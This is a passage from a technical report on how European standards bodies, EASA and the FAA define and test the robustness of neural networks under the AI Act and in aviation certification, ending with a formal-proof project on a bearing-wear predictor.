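Two of the draft's principles limit how much an assessor can expect. Because techniques are not equally mature for every kind of system, a provider may use other measures where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in its documentation. The draft also disclaims any guarantee against all attacks. Both positions are reasonable, since few networks can be verified completely. However, the first lets a provider avoid almost any demanding test, and an assessor would then have to judge the provider's justification instead of a test result.

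According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. These criteria seem likely to be brief, since the table of contents puts the clause on acceptance criteria on the same page as two other testing clauses and the start of the chapter on documentation. That leaves little room for separate limits for uses such as face recognition and credit scoring, so providers will probably have to set their own.

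CEN and CENELEC have missed several dates. They originally had until 30 April 2025 to deliver all the standards. According to its catalogue entry, the draft of prEN 18282 was due to go to enquiry on 27 August 2025. It went on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. The entry gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures at a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025. They aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them for final comments. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote that normally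 follows the enquiry if the enquiry's outcome was positive.

Skipping the vote saves months, but it means that JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, on which it is to start work immediately after publication. If a metrology laboratory points out that a robustness test is too easy to pass, but the enquiry is still positive, the committee can publish the test unchanged. The Commission can then cite it unless it finds the problem in its own review, and providers could rely on the test until a revision replaces it.

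The Commission has cited one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in the Official Journal. It announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity for its quality management but not for the robustness of its product. The announcement came about a year after CEN and CENELEC said they would soon open the enquiry on that draft. At the same pace, prEN 18282 could be ready for citation around May 2027, seven months before the first high-risk duties begin. The robustness standard seems to have been further behind, so at that pace providers would have less than seven months to design and run their tests.

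The Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards fail its review. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Providers can already find methods for assessing robustness in ISO/IEC 24029, a series published by ISO and IEC, the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC. The series covers only neural networks, so it would be of little use for assessing a recruitment system built on decision trees.

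Part 1 is a technical report that surveys the statistical, formal and empirical methods. It also lists performance measures that a tester might want to stay stable, such as accuracy, precision and recall. CEN and CENELEC have adopted it. Tamponi and colleagues consider it highly generic, which is fair but to be expected of a survey.

Part 2, from 2023, deals with formal methods. It requires the user to specify in advance exactly how the network should respond to a change, because a tool can only prove a property that has been stated. It distinguishes four kinds of property: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), describes the same four for statistical methods, using partly different terms.

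Stability means that the output does not change under a specified change to the input. The small network used earlier to illustrate interval bounds, with y = 2·h1 − h2, outputs "stop sign" whenever y is positive. At the input (1, 0.2), this output is stable as long as each input changes by less than 0.35. Unlike local robustness, stability does not require the output to be correct.

Sensitivity concerns how far the output moves when the inputs change. Suppose an engineer allows y to move by at most 0.5 from its normal value of 1.4. If each input can change by up to 0.1, y stays between 1.0 and 1.8, so it moves by at most 0.4 and the network passes. If each input can change by up to 0.3, y can fall to 0.2 or rise to 2.6, and the network fails, even though every value in that range still means "stop sign". This kind of limit suits networks that estimate a quantity, such as the distance to an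 obstacle, because they don't output a class.

An analysis of relevance measures how strongly each input variable influences the output, and a person then judges whether that influence is acceptable. Near (1, 0.2) both hidden units are active and the formula for y simplifies to x1 − 3·x2 + 1, so x2 has three times as much influence as x1, in the opposite direction. If x2 measured the brightness of the sky behind the sign, an engineer would have good reason to distrust the network even if all its answers were correct. But at (0.7, 0.2) the unit h2 is zero and y equals 2·x1 − 2·x2, so the two variables have equally strong influence. The draft of Part 3 warns that the analysis holds for only one data point at a time, that results can vary widely between data points, and that generalising from them amplifies the interpreter's bias.

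Reachability concerns whether a system that a network controls over time can ever enter a given set of states, usually ones to avoid. Suppose a network steers a car whose wheels cross the lane marking when the car is 1.5 metres off-centre. Each second, the steering leaves at most 60% of the existing error, and wind then adds at most 0.5 metres. A car at most 1.25 metres off-centre will be at most 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.5 = 1.25 metres off a second later, so a car that starts within that limit can never reach the marking. If the wind can add 0.7 metres, a car that starts 1 metre off-centre can be 1.3, then 1.48, then 1.59 metres off, crossing the marking in the third second. The network steered in the right direction every time, so a test of single steering decisions might not have revealed the problem.

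Statistical tests are weak at checking reachability, because a sample of sequences can miss the few that end badly. The draft of Part 3 advises using them only if the network has few enough outputs and the tester runs enough sequences to cover the possibilities.

### What the draft of Part 3 would have a provider do

Part 3, in a draft dated 8 December 2025, comes closest to a procedure that an ordinary provider could follow. The provider first defines the domain of use, which is the range of inputs it designed the network for. The draft gives the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany, whose domain includes background noise and cheap microphones but not Austrian German. The provider can still test the recogniser on Austrian German so that users know what to expect, without promising that it works there.

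The provider then lists the disturbances, chooses measures and sets thresholds, all before the assessment. It must justify the thresholds in its documentation and test each disturbance separately where possible, as well as meaningful combinations such as fog at dusk. After the sale, it must regularly collect new data from actual use and check the network against the same thresholds. If the network moves to different hardware, the draft recommends statistical tests for the effects of changed arithmetic, the rounding problem that Szász and colleagues exploited.

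The simplest measure is the drop in performance between normal and changed conditions. The sign classifier's accuracy falls by 8.28 percentage points from German to Belgian photographs and by 14.95 points from German to Chinese ones. It counts as robust to Belgian signs but not Chinese ones if the threshold is ten points, and to neither if the threshold is five. Under the draft, the provider chooses the threshold based on the task, the domain, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice.

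The measure also ignores how accurate the network is to begin with, and no threshold for the drop can fix that. A network that scores 60% on German signs and 58% on Chinese ones drops only two points, so it would pass either threshold while misreading about two signs in five. A small drop means little unless the network must also reach a minimum accuracy.

Other tests count failures directly. To test a network that judges the mood of a text, the tester swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adds a random web address at the end, and records how often the answer changes. The network passes if the share of failures is below the threshold. Nobody has to label the texts, because the test only compares the network's answers before and after the change.

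For very rare failures, the draft refers to methods from reliability engineering, such as multi-level splitting. The tester generates random changes to an input, keeps those that bring the network closest to a wrong answer, generates new changes near them, and repeats. If the tester keeps the worst tenth in each round and reaches actual errors in the sixth, the estimated probability of failure is about 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. A few thousand samples can be enough, whereas plain sampling would need millions. But the result is an estimate, and according to the draft, such methods are not sound in the sense that a proof is.

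The draft recommends two further kinds of measure only for comparing networks with each other. One is based on how well the data separate into classes, and the other on the curvature of the network's outputs. A provider who reported a good curvature score as evidence that its product was robust enough would go against the draft's advice.

An assessor could check whether a provider had followed nearly all of this. For the threshold, though, the assessor would find a number and a justification but no rule for judging either. A European standard that copied this approach seems unlikely to meet the Commission's demand for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, but it would at least stop a provider from choosing the threshold after running the tests.

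### Which documents bind anyone

Providers do not have to follow any of these documents. Only a cited harmonised standard puts the burden of proof on a public authority that doubts a product's compliance.

| Document | Subject | Status | Presumption of conformity with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Citation announced on 19 October 2026 | Yes, for quality management only |
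| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft | No |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, with publication forecast for 12 January 2027 | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of methods | Published, and adopted by CEN and CENELEC | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods | Published in 2023 | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods | Draft of December 2025 | No |

The ISO/IEC parts could gain legal weight if a harmonised standard made a normative reference to them, which turns some or all of the cited document into a requirement. The draft of Part 3 has a normative reference to Part 2, so anyone who claims to follow Part 3 must also meet some of Part 2. But prEN 18282 has no normative references. A provider could still cite the ISO/IEC series as evidence of the state of the art, and a customer could require it in a contract.

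### Few general standards or layers of specific ones

The Joint Research Centre disagrees with Tamponi and colleagues about how JTC 21 should proceed. The centre set out its expectations in a 2024 report, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the centre wants a few requirements that apply across all sectors, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. It also expects the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to guide a provider to suitable tests and measures.

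The best argument for general standards is that few experts are available to write them. JTC 21 has struggled to produce general standards on ten subjects, and a separate robustness standard for each area of high-risk use would multiply the work. A company that sells one image recognition system to hospitals, factories and police forces would then have to follow several standards, which might contradict each other, while a new kind of product might have none. General standards can also be strict without setting any thresholds. They can require every provider to name its disturbances, fix its limits before testing, test combinations and report the failures, as the draft of Part 3 largely does. An assessor can check these requirements as easily for an X-ray classifier as for a recruitment tool.

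Tamponi and colleagues think a standard can hardly be both general and detailed enough. For cases as different as their kidney cancer and tuberculosis networks, a general standard can either require every kind of test, which wastes effort, or let providers choose, which encourages them to pick the easiest test. They also point out that M/593 itself calls for specifications for particular fields where relevant.

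They propose three layers. General standards would set principles and vocabulary. Sector standards would list the relevant disturbances, their causes and possible remedies, according to the use, the data and the type of model. Below these, the standards bodies would maintain a repository of current methods and benchmarks, to which providers could propose additions. For the sign classifier, the general standard would require a list of disturbances, a road traffic standard would list fog, glare, worn paint, stickers and foreign signs, and the repository would identify the best current test for fog. Because benchmarks can go out of date within months, the repository could be updated whenever a better test appeared, without revising the standard.

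The repository is the most attractive part of the proposal, but also the most vulnerable. Its entries would be informative only, so using a recommended test would not give a presumption of conformity. Providers would have an interest in contributing tests that their own products pass, so standards bodies, which already have trouble meeting their deadlines, would have to vet the contributions.

In practice the two sides' positions are fairly close. Josep Soler Garrido, the lead author of the centre's report, and colleagues have also called for guidance on setting acceptable thresholds according to the context of use and its risks. The framework in prEN 18229-2, with its general requirements and its method for adapting them, looks like an attempted compromise. JTC 21's programme also includes specifications for computer vision and for language processing, which divide the subject by technology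 instead of by sector. The two sides still disagree about who should decide how much robustness is enough in a given field. Sector standards would give the decision to a committee of specialists, while general standards leave it to each provider. The specialists seem the better choice for systems that no outsider assesses before they go on sale, which include most of those in Annex III, even if JTC 21 could cover only two or three of the riskiest fields at first.

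### Who writes the standards

People who draft a testing clause can have a commercial interest in it. A company that sells verification tools gains if a standard requires formal proof, and one that runs test centres gains if it requires large samples. Such companies also employ many of the people who understand the methods, and a committee without them might set requirements that nobody can meet. Readers could allow for these interests if they knew who had drafted what, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it does not know which employers or clients the experts in JTC 21 represent. The committee's online platform shows only the national body that appointed each expert. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal who else took part, or whom they represented, unless those people agree.

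Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the meeting minutes. The group based its case on rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which treats harmonised standards as part of EU law and held in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to them.

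The Commission answered that a standard has legal effects only once it has been cited, so the ruling does not cover drafts and minutes. It also disputed the charge that industry dominated the work. In a survey of JTC 21's working groups that began in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the people counted. This does not settle the matter, because some people may have more influence than others and an independent expert can be a consultant with industrial clients. The Commission also argued that industry should have a central role because it has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards.

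Organisations with other interests do hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. All three receive EU funding for their work on standards.

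The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026) that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked her staff to find out whether the Commission could legally require more openness.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them, according to the European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. CEN and CENELEC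 can still keep the experts' affiliations private.

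## The aviation regulator's rules for machine learning

EASA will set the robustness rules for aircraft, because Article 15 of the AI Act applies to them only indirectly, through Article 108. The agency began working on neural networks in 2019, almost two years before the Commission proposed the Act. Its guidance on robustness is far more specific than the public parts of JTC 21's drafts, but its formal rules are still proposals.

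### Why the software standard does not carry over

Software on aircraft normally follows DO-178C, a standard that an international committee wrote and that both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept. Developers split each requirement into smaller ones until they reach lines of code, and record the links. Reviewers can then trace any line back to its requirement and find lines that serve none, which may do something nobody wanted.

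A trained network has no such lines. In the small network used earlier to illustrate interval bounds, y = 2·h1 − h2, the number in front of h2 is −1. If training had produced that number, nobody could trace it to a specific requirement. The only requirement is that y should be positive for stop signs, and whether the network meets it depends on all its numbers together. The traffic sign classifier has more than 1.5 million such numbers.

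*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by three helicopter and avionics engineers (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), describes a similar problem with testing. Under DO-178C, testers have to show that their tests exercise the structure of the code. In ordinary software, this reveals branches that no test has entered. In a neural network, every unit takes part to some degree in every calculation, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The input (1, 0.2) exercises the whole of the small network but doesn't reveal that y turns negative at (0.64, 0.56).

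Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs, although people often describe machine learning as non-deterministic. The difficulty is the lack of a human-written specification of the model's logic, not randomness.

A trained network runs as a program that multiplies and adds numbers, and EASA expects developers to apply existing software guidance, such as DO-178C, to that program. Doing so can show that the program computes the network correctly, but not that the network detects what it should.

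### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software, turned the V into a W in a joint project that ended in March 2020. Their example was a network that guides landings from camera images. A second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, worked out how to move a trained network onto an aircraft's computer, with a camera system that detects other aircraft as the example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes both projects.

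EASA made the W the core of its Concept Paper, a guidance document whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024 and runs to 283 pages. The process serves what EASA calls learning assurance: "planned and systematic actions" that give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the result performs, generalises and withstands disturbances well enough. For the traffic detector, the steps would be roughly these:

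1. Requirements. The applicant (the company seeking approval) sets out what the component must do and defines its operational design domain, or ODD, the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. These might include visibility, the angle of the sun and camera vibration.
2. Data management. The applicant collects and labels images from across the ODD and divides them into training, validation and test sets. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any image with the other two.
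3. Learning process management. Before training, the applicant chooses the type of network and sets acceptable levels for performance, stability and robustness.
4. Training. The applicant trains candidate networks and compares them on the validation set.
5. Learning process verification. The applicant measures the chosen network on the test set and checks its stability and robustness. This is the middle peak of the W.
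6. Implementation. Engineers convert the network for the aircraft's computer, for example by switching to fixed-point arithmetic.
7. Verification of the inference model, which is EASA's name for the converted version. The applicant repeats the main tests and shows that the conversion has not damaged the network.
8. Verification of the verification. The applicant confirms that the earlier checks were complete and that the test data covered the whole ODD.
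9. Verification of the requirements. Conventional methods test the component inside the full system.

In practice, developers go back and forth between these steps. They may collect more images after a bad result on the test set, and EASA warns that they may then need a new test set, because the old one is no longer independent of the network.

Covering the whole ODD is difficult. One method in Issue 02 divides the range of each condition into bands and counts the images in every combination of bands. With ten conditions and five bands each, there are almost 9.8 million combinations. The final check on performance requires coverage only of all pairs of conditions, or 1,125 combinations in this example. That is feasible, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, haze and vibration are combined.

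EASA also asks applicants to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" (objective LM-04). A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data already seen. Issue 02 gives a classic example:

    gap < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. If d is one million and the applicant has ten million images, the bound is about 0.55, so a network with a 2% error rate in training could have an error rate of up to 57% in flight. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take more than 120 billion images. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks.

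A bound based on a separate test set doesn't depend on the network's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent test images are enough to say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. EASA accepts this approach for now. Like other statistical tests, neither kind of bound protects against distribution shift.

### Stability and robustness as separate duties

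Five objectives in Issue 02 deal directly with stability and robustness.

| Objective | What the applicant examines | Means of compliance that EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Managing the effects of changes in training data, random starting values and settings |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model | Test cases with expected fluctuations such as sensor noise, across the whole ODD |
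| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model | Test cases with conditions such as snow and fog, inputs unlike the training data, and "adversarial" cases; possibly formal methods |
| IMP-09 | Stability of the inference model | The same kinds of case as for LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Robustness of the inference model | Test cases with conditions such as snow and fog, and inputs unlike the training data |

LM-11 calls for "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms", so it concerns the training procedure and not any one network. An engineer might replace some of the training images, train the traffic detector again and compare the two networks. If they miss very different aircraft, the first network's good test score may have been partly luck, which tests on that network alone can't reveal.

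For a trained model, EASA defines stability by a formula. Any two inputs that differ by less than δ (here a distance, not a probability) must give outputs that differ by less than ε:

    ‖x′ − x‖ < δ  ⇒  ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

The small network's score y has this property everywhere. Whichever hidden units are active, y changes by at most four times the largest change in either input, so a δ of 0.1 goes with an ε of 0.4. But the network's answer changes where y crosses zero, and two nearly identical inputs on either side of that border get different answers. Any classifier of this kind has such a border, so an applicant has to apply the formula to the scores or show that realistic inputs don't come close to the border.

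LM-12 covers the whole operational design domain (ODD). Proof tools for image networks usually cover only small regions around chosen images, so applicants will have to rely mostly on test cases.

Objective LM-13 concerns robustness "in adverse conditions". EASA uses "adversarial" more broadly here than most researchers do, to mean any test case that does not come from the requirements but may disrupt the component's behaviour. It calls formal methods promising for this objective but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations. It specifically suggests using optimisation tools to search for inputs that break the network, then adding these inputs to the data and retraining. This use of the tools finds failures but does not prove that there are none. EASA has also explored proofs with Collins Aerospace, on a network that predicts bearing wear.

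EASA calls for formal methods more strongly in Issue 02's objective IMP-06, on conversion, where it expects that specific methods, such as formal ones, will be "necessary" to show that the network has kept its properties. This evidence matters because IMP-10 does not repeat the adversarial cases. If rounding on the aircraft's computer changes the network's behaviour, as in the constructions by Szász and colleagues, the worst inputs found on the training computer may not be the worst in flight. The applicant must also assess differences between the two platforms. EASA acknowledges that existing hardware guidance does not cover the peculiarities of graphics processors.

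International standards use "robustness" for what EASA requires under both LM-12 and LM-13. EASA's formula, which allows a movement of up to ε, is closer to what the ISO/IEC 24029 series calls sensitivity than to what it calls stability. If a supplier's report shows, in ISO terms, that its network is robust to camera noise, EASA would treat that as evidence under LM-12 but not under LM-13.

EASA's separation of stability from robustness has a practical advantage. Sensor noise occurs on every flight, so a network that can't cope with it is unfit for use. In heavy snow, however, a system might warn the pilot and switch itself off. But the two categories overlap. EASA lists edge and corner cases under both, and an applicant could argue that light haze belongs to either.

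EASA does not set a numerical limit for either property. The applicant defines the acceptable levels, which "generally depend on the use case". Article 15 leaves a similar gap, but aviation has a better starting point for filling it. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) explains that safety engineers classify each possible failure by its severity and assign it a maximum probability per flight hour. Suppose the traffic detector and any backup are together allowed to miss one aircraft in 100,000 flight hours, and they meet one every ten hours. They may then miss one encounter in 10,000. Someone still has to translate this into a limit for noisy images, but that limit has to fit a safety target that the applicant did not choose freely. EASA also reviews the reasoning before the product flies.

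EASA has also excluded the most dangerous uses for now. Software and hardware items in aviation have a level from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where an error would not affect safety. Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept machine learning components on aircraft only if they contain no items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses no labelled examples, it will accept only level D. It will not accept systems that keep learning in service.

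### From guidance to formal specifications

Issue 02 is not binding. On 10 November 2025, EASA took the first step towards formal rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. These specifications address the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which includes Article 15. Any definition of an appropriate level of robustness for aviation would therefore belong in them.

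Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to systems that assist people (Level 1 in EASA's classification) or work cooperatively with them (Level 2). EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that requirements would depend on how much authority a system has and, as with conventional systems, on how much its failure would affect safety. A network that suggests a radio frequency to the pilot would therefore be subject to less strict requirements than one that steers the aircraft on the ground.

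EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rulemaking on Issue 02. The rules on stability and robustness will therefore probably come from objectives such as LM-12 and LM-13. Numerical limits seem unlikely, since Issue 02 leaves acceptable levels to the applicant. The terms also provide for generic means of compliance, which would matter more to applicants than a restatement of the objectives.

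NPA 2025-07 is a general framework, and a second proposal is meant to connect it to the rules for particular parts of aviation. The terms of reference list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from initial airworthiness and air traffic management to drones and ground handling. EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. It had not done so by September 2026. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses.

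The guidance has moved ahead of the rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers Level 3, advanced automation, where the human may be far away or absent. At that level, a pilot can't be relied on to notice the system's mistakes, so approval would have to depend more on the evidence for LM-13.

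### An industry standard that is running late

Applicants also need an agreed way to meet such objectives. For conventional software, that is DO-178C. The planned equivalent for machine learning is ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), which a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has worked on since 2019. The draft uses the W-shaped process and learning assurance, and leads from system requirements through data and training to the existing standards for software and hardware.

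SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, limits the standard's first issue to supervised models that do not change in service and, on aircraft, to level C and below. The standard excludes information security and human factors, so it would not fully address deliberate attacks. For ground systems such as air traffic control, which have their own assurance levels, the draft covers software levels that EASA said in Issue 02 it would not accept at first. A company could therefore follow the standard and still have a product that EASA would not consider.

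The presentation does not mention formal methods. A supplement, DO-333, covers them for conventional aircraft software, and ED-324 leaves the conventional standards unchanged, so a developer could presumably use DO-333 for a proof about the program that runs a network. It is less clear how much credit the developer would get for a proof that the network itself is robust.

The committee has repeatedly missed its target dates. Its first report, a statement of concerns about existing standards, was due within six months and took at least a year. A ballot on the draft standard that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The target for a companion report with worked use cases has moved from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, so the first users will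 probably have to apply the standard without those examples.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried that ED-324 might not be ready in time for its rulemaking. The delay to EASA's second proposal eases that problem somewhat. If the rules come out before ED-324, applicants will know the objectives but will have to negotiate what evidence is needed for each project.

### Whether EASA has certified a neural network

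Daedalean's traffic detector was an early candidate for approval. Cima and colleagues describe the company's partnerships with the avionics makers Honeywell and Avidyne to bring the first avionics based on machine learning to market. In November 2024, however, Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

In 2025, several manufacturers and suppliers had applications under way. EASA handled them with special conditions and similar project documents based on the Concept Paper, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. No approvals have been publicly confirmed. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed its guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved system. The agency would have had good reason to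 mention one, so it had probably not certified a neural network by then, although an approval for a minor piece of equipment might attract little attention.

### Objectives without methods

Luettig and colleagues criticise the Concept Paper for setting high-level objectives without detailed guidance on how to meet them. They tried the W-shaped process on ADIMA, a system that identifies LEDs connected to an aircraft's computers from their electrical behaviour. One network rejects unfamiliar devices and another classifies the rest. Mistaking another device for an LED could start a fire. The technique could be used for cabin lighting, at assurance level D, or emergency lighting, at level A.

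Researchers report that ADIMA complied with the development process and achieved key EASA objectives, although many others did not apply because they concern people working with the system. They then used the Overarching Properties, a framework that NASA and the FAA support, to check whether the intended behaviour is right, whether the system implements it correctly, and whether anything extra in the system could do unacceptable harm. They found several "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the safety argument, even though ADIMA had met key EASA objectives.

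EASA could reply that it never presented Issue 02 as finished. It warned in the document that current technology may fall short of some objectives, and it expected MLEAP, its research project on test methods, to refine the means of compliance for generalisation and robustness. Excluding levels A and B limits the harm if the methods turn out to be weak. Luettig and colleagues themselves recognise that starting with less critical systems lets both sides refine the details. This is a good defence of guidance, but it is weaker for formal specifications, because applicants need to know what evidence will satisfy an objective once it is part of the rules.

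### A single approval or a continuous one

Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues raise a different objection in *HUCAN*, named after their EU-funded project on certifying automation in air traffic management. They argue that certification must continue throughout a system's life instead of happening once, because traffic patterns, sensors and procedures change, and evidence from the day of approval gradually loses its value.

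EASA has accepted part of this argument. Issue 02 provides for recording data in operation, monitoring safety and performance, and detecting drift, while the model stays fixed. A change to the inference platform requires an analysis of which objectives the applicant must reassess. The remaining objection is that monitoring has to lead to action. If the traffic detector slowly gets worse at spotting a new type of drone, the operator needs a limit at which to retrain it or take it out of service, and retraining means returning to the W-shaped development process.

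HUCAN's own proposals mostly concern the period before approval. Its framework has developers assess an immature design repeatedly, so that they find certification problems before a redesign becomes expensive. Its toolbox contains 15 methods on subjects such as safety, liability and usability. None covers learning assurance, for which Lanzi and colleagues refer to EASA and others. Developers could combine HUCAN's approach with EASA's, but HUCAN does not solve the problem of proving robustness.

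### Rules first or applications first

The FAA has chosen a different order, with individual products first and general standards later. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap in 2024. It encourages companies to bring real products through its existing procedures. Where those procedures are clearly inadequate, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method for that case in an "issue paper".

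One case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a level D function in which the pilot makes the decision. It submitted a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can meet airworthiness requirements. Bezzecchi and two colleagues, including Darren Cofer of Collins, conclude that existing processes can be used to certify new machine learning functions.

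The Collins case is valuable because a regulator and a company had to agree on evidence, but it's also unusually easy. The network imitates an existing algorithm, so engineers can compute the right answer for as many inputs as they like. Issue 02 similarly allows test data for such substitute models to come entirely from a trusted simulation. Nobody has an algorithm that gives the right answer for every photograph of the sky, so the Collins case would be of limited help to the maker of a traffic detector.

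Under Europe's approach, companies know what the regulator will look for before they invest, but the regulator can set objectives that nobody yet knows how to meet. The American approach avoids this problem, though an agreement with one applicant may be of little use to the next. The two approaches are closer in practice. EASA developed the W-shaped process with Daedalean's products in mind and handles early applications case by case, while the FAA takes part in writing ED-324. Both regulators are starting with fixed models and less critical functions.

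They disagree more seriously about what the evidence should cover. The FAA objects that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and then show that the deployed system meets them. The six are precision, behaviour inside and outside the ODD, expected error, confidence in the output, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. On robustness, the FAA has the better argument, because a well-documented training process can still produce a fragile network. But test results are only as reliable as the test data, and judging that data requires the kind of records that learning assurance produces.

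If the FAA and EASA don't agree, companies may have to pay for two certification efforts, which Bezzecchi and colleagues fear could make some products uneconomic. In June 2026 the two agencies announced regular leadership reviews of certification and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). For now, the maker of a traffic detector would have to document for EASA how it found and corrected errors in its data and training, and measure for the FAA how much the installed network's output changes when its input changes. That measurement would also count towards EASA's objective IMP-09, so the maker would not have to repeat it.

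## Formal proof on a neural network that predicts bearing wear

Measuring how much a network's output changes covers only the inputs tested. In a joint project called ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"), EASA and Collins Aerospace investigated whether formal proof could cover the rest. They published the report in April 2023. Their example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing on an aircraft will last.

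### The network and its use

The network estimates a bearing's remaining useful life, as a single number, from a window of recent sensor readings at successive time steps. With a reliable estimate, an airline could replace a bearing when its condition requires it instead of on a fixed schedule.

Collins has released three versions of the network, which Ladner and colleagues describe. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 numbers as input. All three are convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the readings so each filter can detect its pattern anywhere in the window. Further layers combine the results, using the ReLU function throughout. Collins trained all three on the same recordings of components wearing out in flight.

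EASA's project summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, says the estimates are for maintenance on the ground. If an estimate is too short, the airline throws away a good bearing, and if it is too long, a worn bearing stays in service. To limit the risk, aviation authorities restrict how far an airline may rely on such estimates. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) explains that health monitoring can count towards scheduled maintenance, an allowance called "maintenance credit", only for tasks that do not affect safety. Collins also envisages showing pilots the health of components during flight, when an error could matter more.

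### What Collins wanted to prove

Nobody can write down the correct remaining life for every possible set of readings, but engineers know some general facts about how a sensible estimate should behave. Collins turned these into formulas. Below, x is a recorded set of readings, x′ is a changed version of it, and f is the predicted life.

The stability property resembles EASA's formula, except that only some of the readings may change:

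    |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for each i in S, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all other i  ⇒  |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

S is the set of readings that may change. If the network predicts 400 hours and ε is 20, every permitted change must leave the prediction between 380 and 420 hours. In the released properties, S contains between 2 and 16 readings and δ ranges from 5% to 40%.

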